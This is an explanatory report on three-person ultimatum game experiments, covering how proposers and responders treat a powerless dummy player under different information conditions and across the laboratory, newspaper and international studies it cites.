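# Bargaining games with a powerless third player, and the neglect of people who have no say

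## The game and its three roles

In the three-person ultimatum game, a laboratory bargaining game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money among three people, a second accepts or rejects the proposal, and a third receives whatever an accepted proposal gives her but has no move of her own. Economists call this third player the dummy. They began studying her in the early 1990s to understand why people in simpler games share more money than a selfish player would. People might share because they care about fairness or because they fear the other side will refuse. The dummy cannot refuse, so what people give her helps separate the two motives. The game also models a common situation in which two parties make a deal that affects someone who has no say in it.

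### The two games behind it

In the ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer (X) suggests how to divide some money and a responder (Y) accepts or rejects the proposal. If Y accepts, both get what X proposed; if Y rejects, both get nothing. van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, trace the game to an experiment that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982. If both players cared only about money, Y would accept any positive amount, so X would offer the smallest one possible. Real players behave differently. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that the mean offer in the 1982 experiment was 37% of the money and the most common offer was half. In a second round a week later, the mean fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More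 than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, survey later experiments and find that typical offers are 40 to 50% and that responders rarely accept offers well below 20%.

The dictator game takes away Y's choice. X divides the money, and Y, now called the recipient, must accept the result. An X who cared only about money would keep everything, but many people in X's position give something. Güth and Kocher object to treating the difference between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts as a measure of fear of rejection, because the two games differ in two ways. A responder who rejects an ultimatum offer destroys the deal and also lets X know what she thinks of it. Most dictator experiments remove both powers. A cleaner comparison would let the recipient refuse her own share, and X would learn of the refusal but keep his money regardless. Bolton and Zwick called that design the impunity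 game in 1995.

### Adding a player who cannot act

*A three-person ultimatum game to investigate effects of differences in need* (Oppewal and Tougareva, 1992) describes an early experiment with a third player. The responder had to pass on a fixed share (10, 50 or 90%) of any accepted offer to a third person, whom Oppewal and Tougareva thought of as a principal, someone on whose behalf the responder acts. Proposers kept an average of 187.50 out of 300 Austrian schillings when there was no third person, and 155.90 when there was one, although she had no power over them. The design cannot show whether they gave up more out of concern for her, because the sharing rule tied her money to the responder's. A proposer who only wanted to satisfy a responder with a smaller cut also had to raise the whole offer. The experiment also had only twelve proposers.

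In Güth and van Damme's *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1993), X divides 120 points, worth 12 Dutch guilders, into x for himself, y for the responder Y and z for the dummy Z. Each share must be a multiple of 5 and at least 5. All three players get their shares if Y accepts and nothing if she rejects. The experimenters also varied the information condition, meaning what Y sees before she decides: the whole proposal, only her own share, or only Z's share. How much Z receives depends heavily on this condition.

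Y can reject a proposal that gives the dummy, Z, too little, but she cannot transfer points to Z. Suppose X proposes (60, 55, 5) and Y objects to Z's small share. If she rejects the proposal, X loses 60 points, Y loses 55, and Z loses 5. Her veto can protect Z only if X expects her to use it and raises z in advance for that reason.

### What players who want only money would do

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

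Y decides last. She gets at least 5 points if she accepts X's proposal and 0 if she rejects it. A Y who cares only about money therefore accepts every proposal that the rules allow, even when she cannot see her own share, because she knows it is at least 5. X can work this out, so he picks the proposal with the largest x. The other two shares cannot go below 5, so the most he can take is 120 − 5 − 5 = 110, and the prediction is (110, 5, 5).

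If X and Y care only about maximising their own money, Y and Z each get 5 points even though only Y has a veto, because Y would never use it and X knows that. So if proposers in the laboratory give Y far more than Z, they must either expect responders to behave in a way the selfish model leaves out or feel that Y and Z have different claims.

The minimum of 5 matters because it gives Y a monetary reason to accept any offer. *Interregional diversity of fairness concerns* (Goerg, Güth and colleagues, 2007) used a version in which shares can be zero, X picks from a fixed menu, and only X knows how much money there is. A Y who gets nothing either way has no monetary reason to accept or to reject. If she rejects in that case, the most X can earn from 120 points is 100, by choosing either (100, 20, 0) or (100, 10, 10). Since he earns the same from both, even a purely selfish X might give the dummy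 10 points at Y's expense.

Backward induction also rules out many outcomes that Nash equilibrium, a weaker test, allows. If Y plans to reject anything except the equal split and X believes her, his best reply is to propose the equal split. Neither player then gains by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Goerg and colleagues note that the same kind of threat can support any division. Backward induction rules out the threat, because a money-maximising Y who actually faced (110, 5, 5) would take her 5 points.

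Two other divisions are useful for comparison. The equal split, (40, 40, 40), treats all three players alike, whatever they can do. The other, (60, 60, 0), splits the points equally between the two players who act. Güth and van Damme's version rules out that exact division because it has a 5-point minimum and 5-point steps. The nearest possible proposals are (60, 55, 5) and (55, 60, 5). Both give Z the same 5 points she would get from a wholly selfish proposer, so one has to look at y as well as Z's share to tell an X who wants everything from an X who deals fairly with Y and forgets, or discounts, Z.

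### Stake, voice, veto and contribution

Because "powerless" can mean several things, this report uses the term leverage for a player's ability to change another player's payoff by her own action. Güth and Kocher describe a family of games in which leverage varies by degree. If Y rejects X's proposed split (x, y), X gets αx and Y gets βy, where α and β lie between 0 and 1. The ultimatum game has α = β = 0, and the impunity game has α = 1 and β = 0. By rejecting, Y reduces X's payoff by (1 − α)x. This is her leverage over him, and it falls to zero as α rises to 1, even though she can still reject.

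Leverage is easier to trace with four things that a party can have or lack:

- A *stake*: her payoff depends on how the others divide the money.
- A *voice*: she can let them know what she thinks of the division.
- A *veto*: she can stop it.
- A *contribution*: she helped to produce what they divide.

A player who can veto a deal normally has leverage. A player who contributes something has leverage only while they can still withhold it. Being able to speak gives a player no leverage by itself, because speaking doesn't change the payoffs, though it may change someone's mind.

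| Party | Stake | Voice | Veto | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder, ultimatum game | Yes | Yes, by rejecting | Yes | No |
| Dummy, three-person game | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recipient, dictator game | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Punisher, third-party punishment game | No | Yes, by punishing | No | No |

The last row describes the observer in a third-party punishment game, who watches one player divide money with another and may then spend some of her own money to reduce the divider's payoff. She has no stake, because the division doesn't change how much money she has. She cannot cancel the division, but she has leverage because she can make the divider poorer. She is nearly the opposite of the dummy, whose payoff depends on the division but who cannot affect it.

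The dummy, like the recipient in a dictator game, has no say in how the money is divided. But in the dictator game one person decides alone, whereas here two people decide, and one of them could in principle use her veto for the dummy's sake. Adding the dummy lets researchers test whether anyone does.

Every entry in the contribution column is "no" because the experimenter normally supplies the money. Güth and van Damme had their dummies fill in the other players' record sheets and check their earnings, but this added nothing to the 120 points. People share differently when they feel they have earned their position. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got around a third of the money. The players seem to have treated the price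 they paid as a claim on the money, though buying a role is not quite the same as producing that money.

A player can also have a voice without a veto. In one variant of the game in *Three-Person Envy Games* (Bäker, Güth and colleagues, 2015), the responder and the dummy can each refuse only their own share. This gives the dummy a way to object, provided that the others hear of it, but no control over their money. Strictly speaking, she is no longer a dummy in the sense used here, because she has a move. The dummy in Güth and van Damme's game could not refuse even her own share, and Güth and Kocher regret that the design left her "not only choiceless but also voiceless".

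### The other "dummy"

Cooperative game theory, the branch that studies what groups of players can achieve together, uses the same word for something else. There the basic object is a function v that assigns to each coalition S the amount v(S) that its members can secure by themselves. Player i is a dummy if, for every coalition S that does not already include her,

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}).

A dummy player adds to any group she joins exactly what she could earn alone. The *dummy axiom* requires any rule for dividing the proceeds to give her that amount, v({i}), so she should receive nothing if she earns nothing alone.

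Z usually fits this definition too. Without the 5-point minimum, X and Y together can secure all 120 points, because one proposes and the other accepts. Any coalition missing X or Y can secure nothing. Z therefore adds nothing to any coalition, and the axiom gives her 0. The best-known rule that satisfies the axiom is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. X adds 120 when he arrives after Y and 0 when he arrives before her, so his average is 60, and so is Y's. The result is (60, 60, 0), the yardstick from above. A proposer who leaves Z out has therefore not necessarily overlooked her, and can appeal to the principle of rewarding contribution.

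A player can be a dummy under one definition but not the other. Suppose that Z solves puzzles before the game starts and her work raises the pot from 80 to 120 points, which X and Y then divide without her. She has no move in the division, so she is a dummy in the laboratory sense. But if v counts what each group could have produced, the axiom does not apply to her, because X and Y would have had only 80 points without her. The opposite happens on a committee where a motion needs twelve votes and one member has one vote, three have four each, and two have two each. Her colleagues' votes always add up to an even number, so her vote never turns a losing motion into a winning one. She is therefore a dummy in the cooperative sense, even though she speaks and votes like everybody else. From here on, "dummy" means a player without a move. Experimenters have also tested whether people divide money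 as the axiom requires.

### What counts as neglecting her

A report that players "neglect" the dummy can rest on any of three measures.

The simplest is a **low share**. One compares z with some standard, usually a third of the money, and calls a large shortfall neglect.

Another measure tests for **non-response**, which means that Y ignores Z's share when deciding whether to accept a proposal. Let q(y, z) be the probability that Y accepts a proposal that gives her y and gives Z z. Y is non-responsive if q stays the same when z changes and y does not. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, sorted responders in this way. Their game had no dummy, because both responders could reject, but the method also works in games with one. They asked each responder for an answer to every possible proposal. About half set a minimum for their own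 share and disregarded the other responder's. The other half reacted to the other responder's share, with some rejecting proposals that gave her too little and some rejecting proposals that gave her too much. A player who responds to Z's share therefore does not necessarily wish Z well.

The remaining measure of neglect is the **shortfall from solo giving**, which is how much less a person gives Z when she decides with someone else than she would if she divided the money alone. This measure uses people's own generosity as the standard, so no one has to say what Z deserves.

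Two invented examples show how much the three measures of neglect can differ. In the first, X proposes (50, 40, 30). Y accepts, as she would any offer that gives her at least 40, including (75, 40, 5). Deciding alone, X would have given Z 40. Z gets a quarter of the money, which hardly counts as neglect on the low-share measure, but it does on the other two, because Y paid no attention to Z's share and X gave Z 10 points less than he would have by himself. In the second, a different X proposes (60, 50, 10) and would also have given Z 10 if he had decided alone. This Y insists on at least 10 for Z and would have rejected (65, 50, 5). Z gets a twelfth of the money, which counts as neglect on the low-share measure but not on the other two.

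Neglect in the strict sense is non-response, and a low share is only a sign of it. Low shares are the easiest of the three to observe, since a single proposal is enough. To detect non-response, an experimenter needs Y's answers to several proposals that differ in z, and to measure a shortfall from solo giving, she needs a second game with the same people. A proposal that gives Z 5 points doesn't show whether X never thought about her or thought about her and concluded that she had no claim.

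## What proposers give the dummy when others can and cannot see it

Proposers gave the dummy about 10 of the 120 points when the responder could see the whole proposal, and close to the permitted minimum of 5 when the responder could see only her own share. Güth and van Damme found this pattern among 216 undergraduates, mostly economics students, at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Oppewal and Tougareva had already run a game in which the dummy sometimes learned who the other players were and what they had decided. Güth and van Damme instead varied what the responder learned.

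They named their three information conditions after the shares that Y saw before she decided: xyz, y and z. Everyone knew which condition applied.

### How the sessions ran

Half of the students played in what Güth and van Damme call the cycle mode. They went through the three conditions in turn three times, for a total of nine rounds. The other half played in the constant mode and stayed in a single condition for six rounds. A third of the students were proposers, 36 in each mode. They made 324 proposals in the cycle mode and 216 in the constant mode, or 540 in all.

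In the cycle mode, the same people made proposals under all three conditions, so if Z did worse under y than under xyz, that cannot be because the meaner students happened to be assigned to y. The constant mode had only 12 proposers in each condition, so chance differences between groups could matter, but it shows what people do when they never see the other conditions.

No one played with the same partner twice, so proposers had no reason to build a good reputation with any particular player. After each round, all three players learned the full proposal, including any share Y had not seen when she decided.

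### What each player got

The shares below are approximate averages from the later rounds, and X's share is the remainder of the 120 points. The rejections are from all rounds of the cycle mode.

| What Y saw | X kept | Y got | Z got | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three shares (xyz) | About 70 | Close to 40 | Near 10 | 1 of 108 |
| Only her own share (y) | About 75 | About 40 | Close to 5 | 3 of 108 |
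| Only Z's share (z) | More than under xyz or y | Less than Z | More than Y | 18 of 108 |

When the responder (Y) could no longer see the share offered to the dummy (Z), the proposer (X) took about 5 points more, nearly all of it from Z. This was only half a guilder a round, but it was half of what Z had been getting. Y's share barely changed, because Y could see it in both conditions.

Y's 40 points are a third of the money, which is less than the 40 to 50% that responders typically get in the two-person game. Y's share is below that range even as a fraction of the 110 points that X and Y took between them, at 36%. Responders nearly always accepted this, as if they were comparing their share with an equal split among three. Players behave this way in ERC, Bolton and Ockenfels's model of people who care about their own money and their own share of the total.

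Condition z reversed the order. At every stage Y, who had a veto, got less on average than Z, who had no move, because Y could not see what she was being asked to accept. Y's average share started at 17.5 points in the constant mode and 11.67 in the cycle mode, and the two averages were very close in later rounds. Compared with full information, Z got clearly more in the constant mode and about the same in the cycle mode.

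### Z's share as a signal

Z's better treatment in condition z is hard to explain as kindness. In the cycle mode, the same 36 people also made proposals under condition y, where they could have given Z just as much, but by the later rounds they were giving her close to 5. Someone who wanted Z to have more money would want it whether or not Y could see Z's share.

A proposer who cares only about his own money can still have a good reason to give Z more when Y can see only Z's share. Suppose Y sees that Z gets 5 points. She knows that this leaves 115 for X and herself, and that X gave Z as little as he could even though the share was visible. He was probably no more generous with Y's share, which he could hide. If Y expects only about 5 points, rejecting the offer costs her half a guilder and may cost X eleven. X can anticipate that she might reject, so he raises Z's share. Raising Y's share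 wouldn't help him, because she won't learn what it is until after she has decided, so any points he gives up to look decent go to Z.

A greedy proposer can send this signal too. An X who splits the money equally shows Y a z of 40, but so does an X who proposes (75, 5, 40) and keeps about as much as a practised proposer kept under condition y. Y cannot tell the two apart, and responders seem to have been suspicious. They rejected some proposals in which Z got very little and some in which she got quite a lot. Güth and van Damme think that responders took a low z as a sign that the proposer was greedy, and a z between 20 and 40 as a sign that he was pretending to be generous to everyone. The spread of z across proposers was consistently large in this condition.

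This account is better supported for proposers than for responders. For responders, it rests on only 23 rejections under condition z. These came at both high and low values of z, which we would also expect if some responders ignored z and rejected because they assumed they were getting next to nothing. Under either explanation, Y was thinking about her own share rather than protecting Z.

Güth and van Damme describe condition z as by far the best one for greedy demands, but proposers lost some of what they gained by hiding Y's share because Y rejected more offers. In the cycle mode, a proposer who demanded about 75 points under condition y and was rejected 3 times in 108 earned about 73 on average. Under condition z, with 18 rejections in 108, he would have had to demand about 88 to earn as much.

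### Demands rise with experience

X's average demand rose as players gained experience, in all three conditions and both modes. Güth and van Damme had not expected a steady rise. They thought proposers would learn to give less to anyone whose share Y could not see, but would also learn restraint from having offers rejected. Too few offers were rejected for that to happen. Güth and van Damme add that stronger monetary incentives, rather than learning, may explain part of the rise.

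The hidden shares fell surprisingly quickly, given that people usually learn slowly in ultimatum games. In the retrospective by van Damme and colleagues, Binmore, Roth and Samuelson report that simulated players of the two-person game hardly change their behaviour in ten rounds or so. In one simulation, the players took about 6,000 rounds to move appreciably from where they had started. They contrast this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. About half of inexperienced players defect in that game, and more than 90% do so after ten rounds against changing opponents.

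A proposer who cuts a share that Y cannot see earns more every time, as a player does by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cutting a visible offer risks a rejection, and one bad experience may send him back to his old offer, but nothing similar discourages him from cutting a hidden share. The dummy's position under condition y was therefore unlikely to last, even if proposers began with some goodwill towards her.

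Playing under several conditions also made proposers more calculating. They demanded less under xyz and y, and more under z, in the cycle mode than in the constant mode, so the gaps between the conditions were wider. Güth and van Damme suggest that players who meet all three conditions have to think about how they differ, and so better understand what they can get away with in each. They also wonder whether this is why firms like managers who have held many different jobs, though that is a large extrapolation from a game about dividing points.

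Proposers demanded more under condition y in the constant mode than in the cycle mode. The researchers had also considered that guilt might have the opposite effect. A proposer in the cycle mode who gives Z only 5 points under condition y can tell himself that she will do better in other rounds, but a proposer who plays only condition y cannot. Perhaps proposers felt little guilt, or perhaps those who did still found it easy to live with.

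### Who rejected, and why

Responders rejected 39 of the 540 proposals, or about 7%. Of the 28 people who rejected any, 20 rejected one, five rejected two and three rejected three. The overall rate was similar in the two modes, at 6.8% in the cycle mode and 7.9% in the constant mode. In the cycle mode, however, 18 of the 22 rejections came under condition z. In the constant mode, responders rejected proposals at nearly the same rate under condition z (5 of 72) as under the other two conditions (12 of 144).

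A responder in the cycle mode had just received offers of 40 points under conditions xyz and y. When condition z came round again, she could expect much less and would lose little by rejecting an offer. A responder who played only condition z had no better condition to compare it with. Güth and van Damme think these players learned to resign themselves to their fate.

They tested in more detail whether responders rejected because of what had happened to them earlier. In the cycle mode there were 11 rejections under condition z that a previous bad experience could explain, and in 10 of them Y had got fewer than 15 points the last time she was in that condition. This is weak evidence, because Y's shares were generally low under condition z, so most responders who accepted had probably had the same experience. In the constant mode the explanation fits only one of the five rejections, and a single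 responder made three of those five.

Another possibility is that some responders were trying to help later responders by rejecting X's offer. Nobody met the same proposer twice, so a responder who taught X a lesson would not benefit herself, but the next responder might. She would have to be willing to give up her own few points, and Z's larger share, for people she would never deal with.

Güth and van Damme found that experienced responders, in the later rounds under conditions xyz and y, never rejected a proposal purely because it gave Z too little. Bolton and Ockenfels, in their part of the retrospective by van Damme and colleagues, cite this experiment as evidence that the people most likely to sacrifice money to fight an unfair division are those whose own relative standing it hurts most.

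Proposers had little apparent financial reason to give Z 10 points rather than 5 under full information. If Y is sure to accept (70, 40, 10), then X earns more on average by proposing (75, 40, 5), as long as Y rejects it less than one time in fifteen, since 75 × 14/15 = 70. In the cycle mode, responders rejected fewer than one in a hundred of all the proposals they saw in full. Güth and van Damme's explanation is that proposers believed responders would stand up for Z. If so, Z got her extra 5 points because proposers were mistaken. Responders were not in fact prepared to protect her, but a proposer who never tried the smaller share would not find that out.

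### Whether proposers care about fairness for its own sake

Güth and van Damme conclude that proposers have no intrinsic interest in a fair result, and that fairness is a social norm people follow well only when others can check that they do. The best evidence comes from the hidden shares, which were Z's under condition y and Y's under condition z.

Condition z matters especially because it shows that proposers abandoned whatever principle they might have offered for dividing the money when they could hide Y's share from her. A proposer can defend giving Z almost nothing on the ground that she contributes nothing to the deal, but no deal is possible without Y. Proposers gave Y a third of the money whenever she could see her share, and less than they gave Z when she could not.

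All the players saw the complete proposal at the end of the round, so no proposer could hide a greedy split for long. Van Damme, in his contribution to the retrospective, draws on Adam Smith for the idea that people treat others fairly partly because they want others to think well of them. If these students had felt that wish strongly, they would have hesitated to leave someone 5 points when she was about to read the proposal, but they mostly did not. Separate rooms and code numbers made it easier to ignore what the others thought, so the experiment doesn't refute Smith. It does suggest that being seen afterwards was not enough to restrain proposers, and that the responder had to see the share while she could still act on it.

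A recent two-player experiment supports the idea that information matters, though the effect is less dramatic. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, had 374 people in the United States trade as buyers and sellers for 30 rounds. The buyer's value for the good was 70 or 90 units and the seller's cost was 10 or 30. The buyer named a price, and the seller either accepted it or rejected it, which left both with nothing. Each player always knew her own number, and the experimenters varied who knew the other's. They measured inequality as the buyer's share of the possible gain minus the seller's, counting rejected offers and offers that favoured the seller as zero. In the last ten rounds, this gap averaged 10 percentage points when both players knew both numbers, just over 20 when either one alone was uninformed, and 25 when both were.

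Huang and colleagues found that buyers who valued a good highly made lower offers to sellers who didn't know that value, and the sellers accepted them. Suppose the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer offers 40, so the seller gains 30. The buyer also gains 30 if the good is worth 70 to them, but gains 50 if it is worth 90. A seller who doesn't know the value can't tell whether the offer is an even split. A proposer takes advantage of Y in the same way by showing a respectable z and hiding a very low y.

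Still, a purely selfish buyer would aim for a gap much larger than 25 points. Unlike Y under condition z in Güth and van Damme's game, the seller always knew how much she would earn, and she could reject an offer that seemed too low. Nobody was in the position of Z under condition y, who had a hidden share and no veto.

The early rounds are one reason to doubt that proposers have no interest in fairness at all. At the start of the constant mode, proposers in condition z gave Y an average of 17.5 points, 12.5 more than they had to, although she could not see the amount. This looks generous, but some of the excess may have come from proposers who were confused or experimenting, since the rules set a minimum of 5 and they could only err upwards. One cannot tell how much of the early giving was kindness that later faded and how much was confusion. The difference matters outside the laboratory,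 because people who make a certain kind of deal only once in their lives are more like the students in the first round, while professional negotiators are more like those in the last.

Averages can also hide people who kept giving. As an invented example, suppose that in the last round under condition y, 32 of the 36 proposers gave Z the minimum of 5 points and four gave her 20. The average would be 6.7, close to the minimum, even though one proposer in nine gave Z four times what he had to, with nothing to gain by it. Güth and van Damme say there were exceptions to the general pattern, but the averages are so low that only a few proposers could have been generous.

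Later research suggests that people do differ in this way. In two ultimatum bargaining experiments, van Dijk, de Cremer and Handgraaf (2004, *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness*) found that mainly "proselfs", people who tend to put their own outcomes first, used fairness to get more for themselves. The review *If it walks like fairness, and quacks like fairness* (2009) distinguishes instrumental fairness, which serves the bargainer's own interests, from true fairness, which comes from concern for the other side's outcome. It lists social value orientation among the factors that affect which kind people show. Güth and van Damme had expected altruists to demand less than egoists as proposers and to punish greed more readily as responders.

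The experiment supports a narrower claim, that most of these students, after a few rounds of practice, would not give up money for a person whose share could not affect whether the deal went through. The students were Dutch economics students in the early 1990s, and a later experiment put a similar game to newspaper readers to see whether other people behave differently. Van Damme himself drew a less sweeping lesson when he looked back in 2014, saying that his work with Güth had convinced him of the importance of context.

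### Whether responders had a fair chance to object

The evidence about responders is weaker than the evidence about proposers. Riedl and Výrašteková sum up the experiment by saying that neither the proposer nor the responder seems to care about the dummy's well-being. A proper test for responders would need a Y who knows that Z is getting very little, is doing well herself, and can object without losing much. Hardly any of the 540 plays met these conditions.

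Under condition xyz, Y knew Z's share and was usually doing well herself. Rejecting the proposal would have lost her about 40 points, or 4 guilders, and also destroyed Z's 10 points. A responder could care about Z quite a lot and still think this a bad way to help her. Under condition y, Y did not see Z's share, though she may well have guessed that it was small because she had seen the full proposals from earlier rounds. She would have lost just as much by rejecting. Under condition z, Y saw Z's share and had little to lose by rejecting. But she was usually doing worse than Z, so it is unclear whether she rejected for Z's sake or her own.

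The absence of rejections for Z's sake therefore shows only that responders did not care enough to give up a third of the money when doing so would leave Z with nothing. They might have cared enough to give up 5 points to help her. Güth and van Damme also saw only how each responder reacted to the proposals she happened to receive. In the experiment by Riedl and Výrašteková, responders had to answer every possible proposal, and some did reject offers that gave the other responder too little.

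A better test would vary what the third party gets when the responder rejects an offer. *Fairness in bargaining* (2005) did this by paying the third party 0, 5 or 10 dollars after a rejection, so a rejection could leave that person better off.

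## Whether the result holds outside the first laboratory

In November 2001, readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit* played a version of the three-person game by post, fax or Internet. Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007), in *Bargaining outside the lab*, analysed the decisions of 5,132 of them. The readers were far more varied than the Dutch economics students in Güth and van Damme's experiment. The rules also differed, in some ways that favoured the dummy (Z).

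### Readers who decided only once

Each reader made decisions in two roles. As the proposer (X), the reader picked one of 18 ways to divide 1,200 German marks. X could keep from 0 to 1,000 marks, in steps of 200, while the responder (Y) and Z each had to get between 100 and 600. As Y, the reader saw all three shares in each of the 18 divisions and said which divisions he or she would accept.

Güth and colleagues found that older readers and women cared more about equal distributions, and that people who played online were more self-regarding than those who used mail or fax. In *A contest in the German weekly "Die Zeit" as a scientific experiment*, Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2003) contrast two groups: young men with degrees who played online and tried to maximise their own payoff, and older women who wrote in and preferred fair solutions. In a related game, older readers also rejected more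 offers (*Will you accept without knowing what?*). The readers chose the medium themselves, so the Internet effect may only reflect who was online in 2001.

Piazolo (2015), in *Fairness Dominating Human Behavior in Ultimatum Bargaining Game*, reports that about 9% of the *Die Zeit* readers chose the most selfish division available, (1000, 100, 100). One reason such one-shot choices look more generous than the late rounds of the Dutch experiment is that the Dutch players had practised by then, whereas the newspaper readers decided once, before they could find out how rarely responders reject.

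The available choices also mattered. The Dutch students could adjust their demands in steps of 5 points out of 120. A reader who wanted slightly more than a third of the money could not ask for it, because the next step up from 400 marks was 600, half the pot. In *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008) cite earlier evidence that proposers often want a little more than an equal share but settle for the equal split when the only alternatives are much more selfish.

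The minimum share also protected Z. No reader could give her less than 100 marks out of 1,200, or 8.3%, which is the same fraction that the Dutch student proposers gave her on average under full information (10 points out of 120).

Whether the players are students probably matters less. Güth and colleagues compared the readers with students in a laboratory and found that they made rather similar decisions. It is therefore unlikely that the Dutch dummies did badly simply because students were dividing the money, although most of those students were studying economics.

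### The same menu twelve years later

Piazolo used the same 18 divisions in December 2013, scaled up to 12,000 South African rand, or about 1,000 euros. He described the money as an aunt's inheritance. Of his 1,138 participants, 69% were South African and more than a quarter were German, and about 60% were students. Everyone bid for the role of proposer, and the highest bidder among the three people drawn for payment became X. These are the eight most common proposals, in rand:

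| X | Y | Z | Participants who proposed it | Participants who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 61% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 72% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3% | 64% |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4% | 34% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 9% | 48% |
| 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 11% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4% | 14% |

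X gets 4,000 rand in each of the first three rows. Yet moving 1,000 rand from Z to Y lowers acceptance from 96% to 72%, so at least 24% of the participants would accept 4,000 rand as Y but refuse 5,000. They can't have been objecting to X's share, which was the same in both cases. They may have cared about Z, or they may just have preferred equal shares.

When X takes 6,000, the pattern reverses, and Y accepts more often as she gets more at Z's expense. Responders seem to look after Z when X has taken no more than a third of the money, but to look after themselves when he has taken half.

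Given these answers, the equal split was the most profitable proposal. Allowing for rejections, it earned X 3,840 rand on average, compared with 3,000 for the next best proposal, (6000, 5000, 1000). A proposer who cared only about money and guessed the responders' answers correctly would also have chosen the equal split, so the 61% isn't a measure of kindness.

Piazolo's participants also had little to lose by refusing an offer. Only three of them would be paid, so each knew that their answers would almost certainly not count. A refusal did not waste the money either, because Piazolo then drew three new people to receive it. He had to do this three times before a responder's answer allowed a deal, and one of the refused offers was an equal split.

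South Africans proposed the equal split more often than Germans (67% against 48%). Women chose it more often than men, and a larger share of the South Africans were women, but Piazolo says this cannot fully explain the gap.

### When only the proposer knows the size of the pot

Responders in both of those experiments could see how much X kept. Goerg and colleagues hid this amount in their 2007 study of 135 students in Jena, Berlin and Bonn. The pot held 120 points with 75% probability and 80 points otherwise, and only X knew which. Y saw her own share and Z's. If X offered 20 points to each of them, Y could not tell whether he was keeping 40 points or 80.

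The students played once, for 20 US cents a point. Each of them chose a proposal for both pots and responded to 16 possible offers as Y before a random draw assigned the roles. The 2008 paper added 108 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine. Its results for the three German cities match the earlier ones so closely that they appear to come from the same sessions. The two papers therefore do not confirm each other independently.

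Average shares varied by place, from 28 to 35% of the pot for Y and from 15 to 23% for Z. Z's minimum was zero, so a higher floor can't explain why she did better here than in the Netherlands. With the large pot, 32% of the proposers chose the equal split of 40 points each, although this gave up the advantage of secrecy because Y could infer that the pot was large. Only 12% kept 100 points or more. The small pot could not be divided exactly equally, and 47% of the proposers chose (40, 20, 20). Few chose (20, 40, 20) or (20, 20, 40), which are just as equal but leave X with less.

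The responders' answers show whether it paid X to give Z something. Suppose Y is offered 40 points while Z gets nothing, or 20 points while Z also gets 20. X keeps the same amount in both cases, either 40 or 80, and the first offer pays Y twice as much. Yet responders in Jena would have rejected the first offer 21% of the time and the second 6% of the time. The rates were 17% and 11% in Bonn, and about the same in Berlin, at 17% and 19%. Some German responders evidently took Z's share into account. When responders were separately sorted by type, about half accepted any offer that paid them something, and about a fifth also insisted that Z get something.

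These answers gave a selfish proposer a reason to include Z. In Jena, an X who kept 80 of the 120 points would have earned about 75 on average by giving the others 20 each, and about 63 by giving all 40 to Y. Goerg and colleagues calculate that (80, 20, 20) was the most profitable proposal for the large pot in all the sessions held only in Germany. It gives Z a sixth of the money, close to what she got on average. But in the Dutch experiment, the responders gave X hardly any financial reason to be generous to Z.

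Goerg and colleagues think that proposers held back for other reasons too. In the sessions held entirely in Jena, proposers expected most responders to accept a demand for about 96 points, but on average they asked for only 63. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "most" could mean barely more than half. If 55% of responders accept a demand for 96 points, it earns 53 on average, less than a demand for 63 that nearly everyone accepts.

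Students in Jena made similar proposals whether the other two players were in the same laboratory, in other German cities, or in Israel and Palestine. There is weak evidence that distance hurts the dummy, Z. When Goerg and colleagues sorted proposers into types, 16% of those in the three-city sessions shared the money with Y and left Z nothing, while none in the Jena-only sessions did. But the Jena-only group had only 27 people, and the three-city group included students from two more universities.

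The proposer's own location mattered more. In the three-city sessions, proposers in Bonn kept 46% of the pot on average and those in Berlin kept 55%. In the international sessions, Palestinian responders rejected even offers of 60 points or more 33 to 64% of the time, which remains unexplained. Goerg and colleagues suggest that these responders may not have believed the experiment was real, but could not check this.

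The two papers also have conflicting results on whether Y minds not knowing the size of the pot. Responders rejected ambiguous offers more often than clear ones in the 2007 analysis, but less often in the 2008 analysis of the three-city sessions. If both papers use the same German data, the answer depends on the statistical model, and neither result should carry much weight.

### Bought roles and the cost of giving

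People might give the dummy little because they feel entitled to the proposer's role, or because every point she gets leaves one less for them. Piazolo's experiment provides some evidence on both.

His participants were willing to pay 1,870 rand on average to be the proposer, which might have made them feel entitled to more of the money. He then asked them to decide again, with roles assigned at random after they had chosen. The share of equal proposals rose from 61% to 85%, and the gap between Germans and South Africans shrank from 19 percentage points to 11.

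Entitlement may not explain the whole change, because the new rule also changed what a selfish person should do. Someone who is equally likely to be X, Y or Z can expect 4,000 rand from any accepted division, so the best choice is the one that responders are most likely to accept. This was the equal split, which 97% of participants accepted. A cautious person would also prefer it because it removes the risk of ending up as Z with 1,000 rand. To test entitlement alone, an experimenter would have to compare proposers who earned or bought the role with proposers who got it by luck, and tell both groups their role before they decide.

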